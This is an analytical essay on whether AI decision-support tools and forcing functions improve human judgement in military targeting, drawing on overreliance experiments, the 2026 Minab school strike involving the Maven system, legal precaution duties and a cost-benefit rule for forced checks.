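*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an experiment that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee controlled a simulated remote weapon and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person appeared near friendly troops. The trainees could fire only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct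 labels like those produced by object-recognition software, some had incorrect labels, and others had none.

The labels did not significantly affect whether trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees relied on what they could see, partly because the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. People may also be more comfortable trusting their eyes than an unfamiliar tool.

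But the trainees often misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera, and trainees made far fewer correct decisions when it was a camera. If the published model is an ordinary logistic regression, its estimates for the sharper video imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time with the rifle and 29% with the camera. They apparently shot most of the people carrying cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes, so this looks more like underreliance than healthy scepticism.

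The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Labels could have changed the chance of a correct decision by around ten percentage points without the researchers detecting it. The published analysis also did not test whether correct labels helped more when the person carried a camera. The labels only described what was on the screen, and trainees still had to judge whether the person was hostile, so the experiment provides little evidence about software that recommends firing.

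### Why the results differ

How well users can see the target probably explains part of the disagreement. The students looking for camouflaged soldiers saw each photograph for less than a second, while the Australian trainees had about 20 seconds of video. The virtual-reality experiment is the best evidence for this because the same soldiers saw both near and distant figures, and they seem to have relied on the advice to different degrees depending on distance.

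The aids also differed in accuracy. Kahn and colleagues' advice and the Australian labels were right about half the time, while Dzindolet's aid was right up to 90% of the time. A military is unlikely to adopt a system that is wrong half the time, so experiments with such poor advice may underestimate how much soldiers would rely on a real system, particularly after months in which it was nearly always right. Dzindolet and colleagues found that accuracy made no difference to the overall pattern, but they told students early on how accurate the aid was instead of letting them learn this from long experience.

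The Israeli results suggest that high stakes may make people more cautious about machines, but the stakes in all of these experiments were imaginary. Someone considering a strike in a survey has no comrades under fire and no commander waiting for an answer. Real danger could make an operator more careful, but it could also make rejecting a warning seem too risky. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming straight at them, so as they saw it, ignoring the computer could have killed them.

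Workload is another possible cause, but none of these experiments isolated its effect on military users. In the virtual reality experiment, soldiers in every condition had to watch for civilians in windows while identifying the approaching figure. In civilian experiments, time pressure usually increased overreliance when people saw the advice from the start. If soldiers respond the same way, the surveys will overstate how careful they are when several possible targets appear at once.

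The effect of experience is hard to isolate because the studies gave cadets, trainee officers, active-duty soldiers and college students different tasks. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. They also point out that overreliance may come from an organisation's procedures rather than an individual's judgement, if the organisation instructs soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The Army's training of Patriot crews is an example. An experiment in which people decide alone, with no orders about how to treat the advice, would not detect that problem.

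### Forcing functions remain untested on military operators

None of these experiments randomly assigned military personnel to use either a forcing function or an ordinary display. Kahn and colleagues required everyone to answer first. Dzindolet and colleagues compared the two orders only across separate experiments with students. *Black Box Warfare* gave people extra information to read but did not require them to respond to it. Shah and Bliss made people accountable for their decisions in a simulated combat task, but they tested undergraduates. It is therefore unknown whether a commit-first design, a delay or a justification requirement would reduce soldiers' errors.

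Researchers could fairly easily test directly whether answering first helps. They could repeat the aircraft task with an aid that is right 90% of the time, show half the soldiers the advice immediately and require the others to answer before seeing it. They would need to count final errors separately for right and wrong advice, and for friendly and enemy aircraft, because answering first might save some friendly aircraft from a wrong "enemy" label but lose others when soldiers reject a correct "friendly" one. They should also include some pictures too unclear to judge by eye. If soldiers cannot tell what they are looking at, recording a guess first may not help them notice that the machine is wrong.

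## Military pressure to shorten the targeting cycle

A targeting cycle is the series of steps by which a military finds a possible target, decides whether to strike it, strikes it and assesses the result. Armed forces have long tried to shorten the cycle, and AI now does in minutes some steps that used to take hours. A forcing function would add back some of that time. Whether a military can accept the delay depends on the target, because an incoming missile leaves less time for a check than a building does.

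### The steps, and how much time they allow

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of a 2026 strike on an Iranian school, lists the six phases of the US joint targeting cycle:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance on targeting.
2. Staff develop and prioritise targets, and confirm that each one is a lawful military objective.
3. They analyse which weapons or other capabilities would have the desired effect.
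4. The commander decides what to strike and assigns forces.
5. The assigned units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess the result, which may lead to another strike.

In deliberate targeting, staff work through these phases in advance, sometimes years before a war. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff did not plan for or that appear only briefly. Crews find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon, fire and assess the result, a sequence often called the kill chain. Defence against incoming weapons is even faster.

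| | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting | Defence against incoming weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical target | A naval base | A mobile missile launcher | A ballistic missile |
| Time to decide | Days to years | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes |
| Main cost of waiting | The enemy may move people or equipment out | The target may escape | The weapon may hit |

Automated air defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, but Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that they do so only within narrow limits people have set in advance. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado falls in this third column. Most of the argument about AI and speed since 2023 concerns the first two.

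### Why militaries want to move faster

Suppose a launcher fires a missile at a base and drives away ten minutes later. If the base's defenders need fifteen minutes to locate the launcher, match it to an aircraft and get approval, they will hit an empty field or whatever has since moved into it. If they need only five, they can prevent the next launch. Delay therefore puts the defenders at risk, and it can put civilians at risk too, because information about a moving target goes out of date while people discuss it.

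Opponents are also accelerating, so a military that keeps its old pace may lose ground. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials valued speed because it let them disable Iranian forces faster than Iran could restore them. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

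This view is also official policy. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. The strategy treats military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect systems. It concerns how fast to adopt AI and does not order anyone to spend less time reviewing a target, but an organisation that measures itself by speed will tend to see a review as a delay.

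Some of the pressure comes from demand for new targets and has little to do with targets escaping. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official said that after about two weeks of any conflict, a military has worked through its target list and starts demanding more and asking how fast its staff can generate them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, similarly complained to O'Connor that leaders in the war with Iran had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Finding targets faster is plainly useful against a launcher that is about to drive away, but less obviously useful when planners have run out of things they wanted to hit.

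### What the speed figures count

The main US targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project that used AI to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Maven now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. It can also suggest targets, rank them, and propose which unit should strike and with what weapon. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaced eight or nine separate systems.

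Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Maven condenses hours or days of work into minutes. This is plausible because much of the old work consisted of moving information from one program to another. But the figure describes how long it takes to prepare a strike, and doesn't show how long anyone spends deciding whether the target has been identified correctly.

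A second often-quoted figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. About 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison counts only the people in the cell, not the analysts elsewhere who watch a site for years and keep its database entry up to date. Software that makes a cell faster does not reduce the need for those analysts, and may increase it by letting the cell use entries faster than the analysts can check them.

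Neither figure measures accuracy. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as poor weather. Maven has changed a great deal since those results. They also cover recognising objects in images, which is a different task from keeping a list of fixed buildings. More recently, an official at Anthropic, whose Claude model worked inside Maven, told Defense One that the company's main worry was that it had not validated Claude for compiling target lists.

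If software cuts the time needed to prepare a strike from three hours to ten minutes, staff could check the target for an hour and still finish much sooner than before. They could also use the time saved to prepare more strikes, and the campaign against Iran suggests that a military at war is likely to choose this.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 connected with industry. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) cite reports of about 5,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated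 by xAI's Grok model, and mention a Pentagon ambition of 1,000 targets an hour.

| Reported figure | Average interval between targets |
|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 5,000 in 96 hours | 69 seconds |
| 13,000 in 38 days | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour (ambition) | 3.6 seconds |

Staff could have spent longer reviewing each target than these intervals suggest, because many people work at once and much of the list had been compiled before the war. If each target on the first day needed ten minutes of one person's attention, the total would be about 167 hours, or 21 people each working an eight-hour shift. A command the size of Centcom (US Central Command) could surely find that many, so tempo alone did not make careful review impossible in February. The Pentagon's reported ambition of 1,000 targets an hour would require far more staff, since the same ten minutes per target would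 keep 167 people busy at every moment of the day.

No official figure for the time spent on each target is public. Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence. The most detailed account comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Erfan (2026) retells it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. According to this account, Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and staff had much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars.

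Officially, people make the decisions. Cooper described the AI tools as helping leaders, and Klare notes that human officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the kill chain. These assurances may be accurate, but they do not explain what the review involves.

### The strike on the Minab school

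On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from just over 150 to 182. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and the US government has not formally accepted responsibility, so most of what follows relies on anonymous officials, satellite images and a UN inquiry.

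The school building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. Just Security describes a new fence, three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base, and Centcom officers reportedly drew up coordinates from that entry.

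An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

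A former analyst at the agency, whose testimony Woodcock and Dorsey take from a Sky documentary, described this as normal. Rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but Iran had hundreds of thousands of potential targets and staff had fully developed only a small fraction. Analysts routinely warned their superiors that records had gone years without review. If this account is right, the error was in the database before anyone connected an AI system to it. The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, long before such systems existed, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map.

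The most important disclosure for interface design came in July. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026), citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

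The software showed a prompt to check before the strike, but like the word "Verify" in Skitka's flight simulation, it evidently allowed people to carry on without checking. Nobody has published how many alerts there were. If most of the list was out of date, commanders may have faced thousands, and the alert for the school would have looked like all the others. Habituation would explain that failure, but commanders may instead have deliberately accepted the risk, which would be a different failure that habituation does not explain.

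Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict:

- In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources agreed. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, on a list that people had built up over decades and that military lawyers had examined, whereas AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets.
- In September, Bloomberg's sources included overreliance on AI among several causes. As Erfan retells it, some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not.
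- EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.
- Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

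These accounts can be reconciled, because people may have relied on AI too much even if it did not misidentify the building. If staff assumed that Maven would catch stale data, and took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, they made an error of omission typical of automation bias. If Maven also put the site on a recommended list, then approving it was overreliance in the strict sense. 三村 (2026), in *米軍、AIの標的選定ミスでイランの小学校を攻撃*, a Japanese summary of the same reporting, lists claims that nobody has established, including that Maven malfunctioned and that AI decided on an attack independently.

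Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti's sources. If something had seemed odd, they might have sent it for computer analysis of changes between satellite images, but without an older image to compare, they would have had little reason to doubt the label. A second reviewer who reads the same database entry will agree with the first, just as the Patriot crew would probably have agreed with their computer. An internet search would have helped more, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

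The Decoder describes another safeguard, an optional procedure called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this for first-day strikes. It is still unclear whether Centcom used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also said the targeting career field had withered over two decades, and in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

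Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. This could be an improvement, since software can compare thousands of entries with recent images and public maps. But it could also encourage the assumption that reportedly misled staff in February, that the system will catch any error.

### What later inquiries found

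Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The next day, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school building "the intended point of impact", which would rule out a missile aimed at the base next door that missed. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the United States had not sufficiently verified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site before relying on it. Failing to confirm a recent report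 is a different mistake from using an old database entry, although both may have happened. The US government did not answer the mission's June request for information, so the mission could not check its conclusions against American records.

The military's own review has been slow. Cohen describes three stages of assessment after a strike, ending with a full analysis of satellite imagery and other intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Staff completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, an omission that sources called unprecedented for such a prominent case. A US official replied that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. Investigators had submitted their findings to Centcom in April, but O'Connor reports that the Pentagon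 had still not released them in late November.

This delay matters for improving the decision process because assessment is when a military can count its errors. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine gave it. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can make this kind of error faster.

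### Fewer people to ask about civilians

The Pentagon had created a body of specialists whose work included challenging such assumptions. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Even then, progress had been slower than planned because hiring was difficult and the steering committee gave weak guidance.

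In February 2025, senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. The Secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but the department acted as if the programme were ending. It stopped funding a platform for data on civilian harm, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. One combatant command had largely given up its programme staff and functions by March 2025. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer be complying with a policy that federal law requires. The Under Secretary for Policy replied that reviews were under way and that a plan to ensure compliance was not needed.

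The department also asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal part of the programme's legal basis, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. One affected body, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, had once employed 40 civilians and trained 212 people from combatant commands, intelligence agencies and elsewhere, according to The Intercept (2026). In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties. The Intercept (2026) also reports that Hegseth had fired the military's top lawyers, who advise commanders on the laws of war.

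Centcom's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's account as retold by Erfan, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. If the team had spent the 20 working days before the war reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets, ten people could have given each target roughly an hour and a half, and one person about ten minutes. For targets chosen in advance, such staff cuts can reduce review time as much as faster software does. A full team might still have missed the school, but its members would have had a reason to look for schools.

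### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about very short reviews comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the officers, the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

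The Israel Defense Forces denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts combine information from different sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to check that it meets the legal and military criteria.

The reply disputes what the software does and describes a rule for how people should use it, but does not give the time that analysts actually spent. The officers' account depends on a few anonymous people and cannot show how common the practice was. If the officers described it correctly, the more serious problem was what they checked. Confirming that a target is male catches women the system marked by mistake but not men it wrongly marked as militants, so spending two minutes on the same check would hardly have helped.

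### Feasible precautions

Under international humanitarian law, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty is set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. If there is doubt about a place such as a school, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security explains that these rules are widely regarded as customary law, which binds all states. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

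What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including the time and resources available. A Patriot crew with one minute is required to do less than a planner with a month. Just Security argues that the Minab strike is hard to reconcile with this standard, because the building was fixed, unclassified images showed its new use, and the entry was years out of date.

The question is harder when the attacker has created the time pressure. The school was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. A commander could fairly argue that postponing the whole campaign to recheck thousands of entries might have cost the advantage of surprise. That argument is much weaker for a single building with an out-of-date warning, because staff could have left it off the first day's list. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that if militaries come to regard very fast targeting as normal,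 they may also come to regard any precaution that slows it down as infeasible.

Legal opinion differs on whether a breach of this duty is a crime. Just Security considers a prosecution under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court unlikely, because the statute requires intent and the evidence pointed to a mistake. It suggests that dereliction of duty under American military law would fit better. The UN mission went further and concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian building. The bypassed warnings make that conclusion easier to defend than it was in March, but it still depends on what the warnings contained and who saw them.

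The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it relies on training, which only partly reduced overreliance in Skitka's flight simulation.

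### Does human approval still do anything?

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that speed and scale weaken human approval. A person who faces thousands of suggestions, on a screen that hides where the data came from, is still formally in charge but ends up approving them without questioning the underlying intelligence. In their view, friction gives people room to doubt and verify, so software that removes it for efficiency removes the verification too. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, similarly worries that approval could become a formality.

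Michael Santoro, a professor of management, takes nearly the opposite view in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He agrees that a hurried person is a poor safeguard, but concludes that militaries should stop depending on one. His example is a white van that might belong to the enemy. Any rule for attacking vans will miss some real threats and hit some innocent people, and reducing one error increases the other. He argues that accountable leaders should decide how to balance these errors in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, so that a frightened operator doesn't have to decide again for every van.

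Santoro also answers the objection that people understand context better than machines. He argues that designers can build contextual cues into a model if the cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that a stressed soldier will probably not handle a situation well if it is too new for a model with extensive data. He would have people set the system's limits beforehand, then watch for signs that it is failing in general, instead of second-guessing each decision. He argues that this approach is compatible with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not say that a person must approve every attack.

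The argument is strong where the operator has no more information than the system and no time to get any, as in air defence. It is much weaker for deliberate targets. Someone reviewing a building has days to look at a newer photograph or search for the building's name, and need not rely on intuition. In a new situation, a person can also decline to strike until more is known. A designer could program a system to do the same, but that would build in a pause, which is an argument for friction.

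The Minab strike raises problems for both sides. Santoro wants safeguards in the design, but the target platform had one, and commanders reportedly bypassed it. Limits set in advance don't protect anyone if commanders can waive them when they are in a hurry. Critics of tempo, however, have to explain why the error went uncorrected for about ten years before the war, when nobody was striking 1,000 targets a day and staff had reviewed the building several times. Speed probably mattered at the end, when someone had to decide whether to spend time on an out-of-date entry that came with a warning. Experiments on soldiers don't show how much difference it made, because none has involved approving targets at anything like this rate.

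The two sides also disagree about blame. Santoro thinks responsibility can extend to engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders, in proportion to what each knew and did, as military law already distinguishes mistakes from negligence. Woodcock and Dorsey reply in effect that this will be difficult in practice, because systems that combine many sources make it harder to trace what information was available and who ignored it. A record of who dismissed which warning, and why, would make this easier to trace, whichever side is right about the value of the approval.

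Summers accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it rather than abandon it. He argues that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must stay human. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still divide a coalition or lose the help of local informants. Faster and more accurate identification helps the legal adviser, but the policy adviser still has as much to consider for each target, and has more targets to review.

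## When and where a forced check is worth its time

Forcing functions prevent some wrong acceptances, cause some wrong rejections and take time. Whether a check is worth having depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of error and the delay would do. A simple inequality combines these factors and helps explain why a check that makes sense for a building may be dangerous when a missile is approaching.

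### The break-even rule

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *p* of its recommendations. A forcing function raises the user's accuracy by *g* when the machine is wrong and lowers it by *l* when the machine is right. Let *A* be the cost of a wrong acceptance, *R* the cost of a wrong rejection, and *D* the cost of the delay per decision. The check is worthwhile if

p × g × A > (1 − p) × l × R + D

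The left side is the average harm that the check prevents per decision, and the right side is the average harm it causes.

The 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues provides rough values for *g* and *l*. When the simulated AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, so *g* is 0.19. When it was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%, so *l* is 0.05. If the two errors are equally harmful and the delay costs nothing, the break-even error rate is

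p = l / (g + l) = 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%

The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, only just above this rate, which is why forcing hardly changed people's overall scores. With a more accurate machine, the check is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection:

| Machine's error rate | How many times worse a wrong acceptance must be |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8 |
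| 10% | 2.4 |
| 5% | 5 |
| 1% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 263 |

Even the larger ratios are realistic for some decisions. If staff wrongly reject a building as a target, they can usually look again and strike it the next day, but they can't undo a strike on a school.

Delay matters more when the target can move. Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time, and hitting the wrong vehicle is 20 times as bad as letting a missile launcher escape. If the check leads people to reject an extra 19 in 100 wrong recommendations and an extra 5 in 100 right ones, then, measured in escaped launchers, it prevents harm of 0.05 × 0.19 × 20 = 0.19 per decision and causes harm of about 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05. The net benefit is about 0.14, so the check is worthwhile unless the delay lets a launcher escape in more than about one decision in seven.

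These figures are only illustrative. The estimate of *l* has a standard error of about four points. A true loss of 1 point would give a break-even error rate of 5%, and a loss of 13 points would give 41%. The results for the veterinary radiologists implied a break-even rate of a third. Nobody has measured either number for people who review military targets.

The gain also depends on what the user can check the recommendation against. People in the meal experiment had the photograph, but a reviewer who has only a faulty database entry will gain almost nothing from a pause. If *g* is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero too, however serious the error would be.

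### What thirty seconds costs

A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 targets adds up to 8.3 hours of a reviewer's time, or about one shift. If all the targets must be reviewed within a day, one reviewer working around the clock has 86 seconds for each, and the wait takes up about a third of that. Ten reviewers on the same schedule have just over 14 minutes for each target, and the wait takes up 3.5% of that.

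A short check can therefore seem to take too much time when the real problem is a lack of staff. Suppose a lone reviewer spends 80 seconds on each target and can just get through 1,000 a day. Adding a 30-second check to each target cuts the total to about 785 and leaves 215 waiting. A commander may well blame the check for the backlog and remove it, although a second reviewer would clear the backlog with time to spare.

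Longer checks need more people, but not implausibly many for a large command:

| Time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8.3 hours | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 125 |

Extra staff help when there are many targets, because people can review different ones at the same time. Ten reviewers, for example, can each spend 14 minutes on a different building. But extra staff don't add time to decide about a single urgent target, such as a missile that a Patriot crew has at most a minute to assess.

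### Checking only some cases

Checking 100 targets for five minutes each takes 8.3 hours, the same as checking 1,000 for thirty seconds each. The longer check is a better use of the time if designers can choose the right 100.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a wrong acceptance is five times as harmful as a wrong rejection, and *g* and *l* are the same as before. Checking every case prevents about 9.5 wrong acceptances and causes 47.5 wrong rejections, so the benefit and the harm cancel out. Now suppose a flag picks out 100 cases that include 25 of the errors. Checking only those cases takes a tenth of the checks and prevents about half as many wrong acceptances, but it causes fewer than 4 wrong rejections. The net benefit is equal to avoiding 20 wrong rejections.

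Designers can trigger a forced check in several ways. The model's uncertainty is the easiest trigger to use, because many systems already calculate a confidence score, but it misses errors the system makes with high confidence. High stakes are a more robust trigger, because designers can require a check on every irreversible action without knowing where the system makes mistakes. In a bombing campaign, however, nearly every action is irreversible, so nearly every action would require a check.

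Disagreement between sources is probably the most useful trigger for a forced check meant to catch errors like the one at Minab. The software could flag any building whose database entry conflicts with a recent photograph or a public map. The sources have to be independent, because two models that use the same out-of-date entry will agree.

With any selective check, people may take the absence of a flag as clearance, as some staff using Maven reportedly did before the Minab strike. Adding some random checks would show reviewers that unflagged cases can also be wrong, and would let the organisation estimate how many errors its triggers miss.

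### Choosing the help for each user

Software can also learn which kind of help suits which user. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) explain how their program learned this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper on prescribing exercise. First, 142 people chose between two sets of exercises for each of a series of fictional patients. The program gave them one of four kinds of help, more or less at random: none, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or advice on request.

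The program then sorted these decisions by five features, which together make 64 combinations. Three features described the user: need for cognition, score on the opening questions, and record on the concept involved, such as safety. The other two were the concept itself and whether the AI was right. When the aim was accuracy, the method amounted to finding which kind of help had most often led to a correct answer in each combination.

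The program learned to mostly show the recommendation or the explanation when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it usually showed people high in need for cognition nothing, and showed people low in it either nothing or a button to request advice. For people in the low group, the button was much the same as showing nothing, because they opened on-request advice only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the high group.

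With this policy, people sometimes did better than the AI. In the first experiment, those high in need for cognition got 75% of answers right, compared with 71% for the AI and 59% for people working alone. In the second, those low in need for cognition got 77% right, compared with the AI's 73%.

But the program's "uncertainty" signal was whether the AI was actually right, which no real system can have and which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. With only two options, that signal also reveals the correct answer, so the program could have reversed every wrong recommendation and scored 100%. The results therefore show what selective help can achieve with a perfect warning signal. Help based on a real confidence score would do less well, perhaps much less.

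The second experiment also casts doubt on a common assumption about forcing functions, that people who think harder about advice catch more of its errors. When given an explanation alone, people low in need for cognition learned more than when given a recommendation with an explanation, but they also followed more bad advice. The explanations for wrong recommendations were true but irrelevant. For example, someone who wanted flexibility was told that running would give an intense workout. Apparently some people thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

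### The Navy's displays of evidence

In the 1990s, the US Navy worked on similar problems in Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a research programme it started because of the Vincennes shootdown. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that experienced teams in early simulations mixed up track numbers and misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending. Some teams also kept their first assessment of a track regardless of what they learned later. People have suspected all of these mistakes on the Vincennes.

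The researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, who works with the captain on decisions about threats. It plotted each aircraft's past movements, and a later version added an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. One panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, what was still unknown, and what the captain would have to assume to accept the assessment. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming it was armed, and the captain could send a friendly aircraft to find out.

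Nobody had to read this panel, so it was not a forcing function. A designer could make it one by requiring the captain to respond to the strongest evidence against the assessment before firing.

In a trial, eight expert teams each ran two simulated missions with the display and two without it. With the display, they identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through the missions, but not late in them. They were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data.

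These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern noticing real threats. The published measures do not include how often teams attacked harmless aircraft, the error that prompted the programme. The researchers also lacked the resources to test each panel separately. Officers said the evidence panel was especially helpful when data conflicted and they had time to think, but they spent more time on the panels they could read at a glance.

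In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher describe later work on the evidence panel, work that began after Navy users found the panel's method of ranking threats too simple. In their studies, experienced personnel looked first at the most informative evidence, such as an aircraft's origin and its response to an IFF query. When a piece of evidence did not fit, there was no sign that they changed their minds about the type of aircraft. In about 36% of such cases, they explained the evidence in a way that fit their original idea.

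Displaying contrary evidence may not be enough, because people can see it and explain it away. Sometimes they will be right to, since real aircraft rarely match a textbook pattern. Liebhaber and Feher recommend showing the threat level as high, medium or low, because air defence officers felt a number implied too much precision. They also recommend showing how the level has changed and listing the relevant evidence in full.

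### Is there time to think?

The same Navy programme trained officers to decide when to stop and think. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, call this decision the "quick test". An officer should probably act at once unless three conditions hold:

1. The risk of delay is acceptable.
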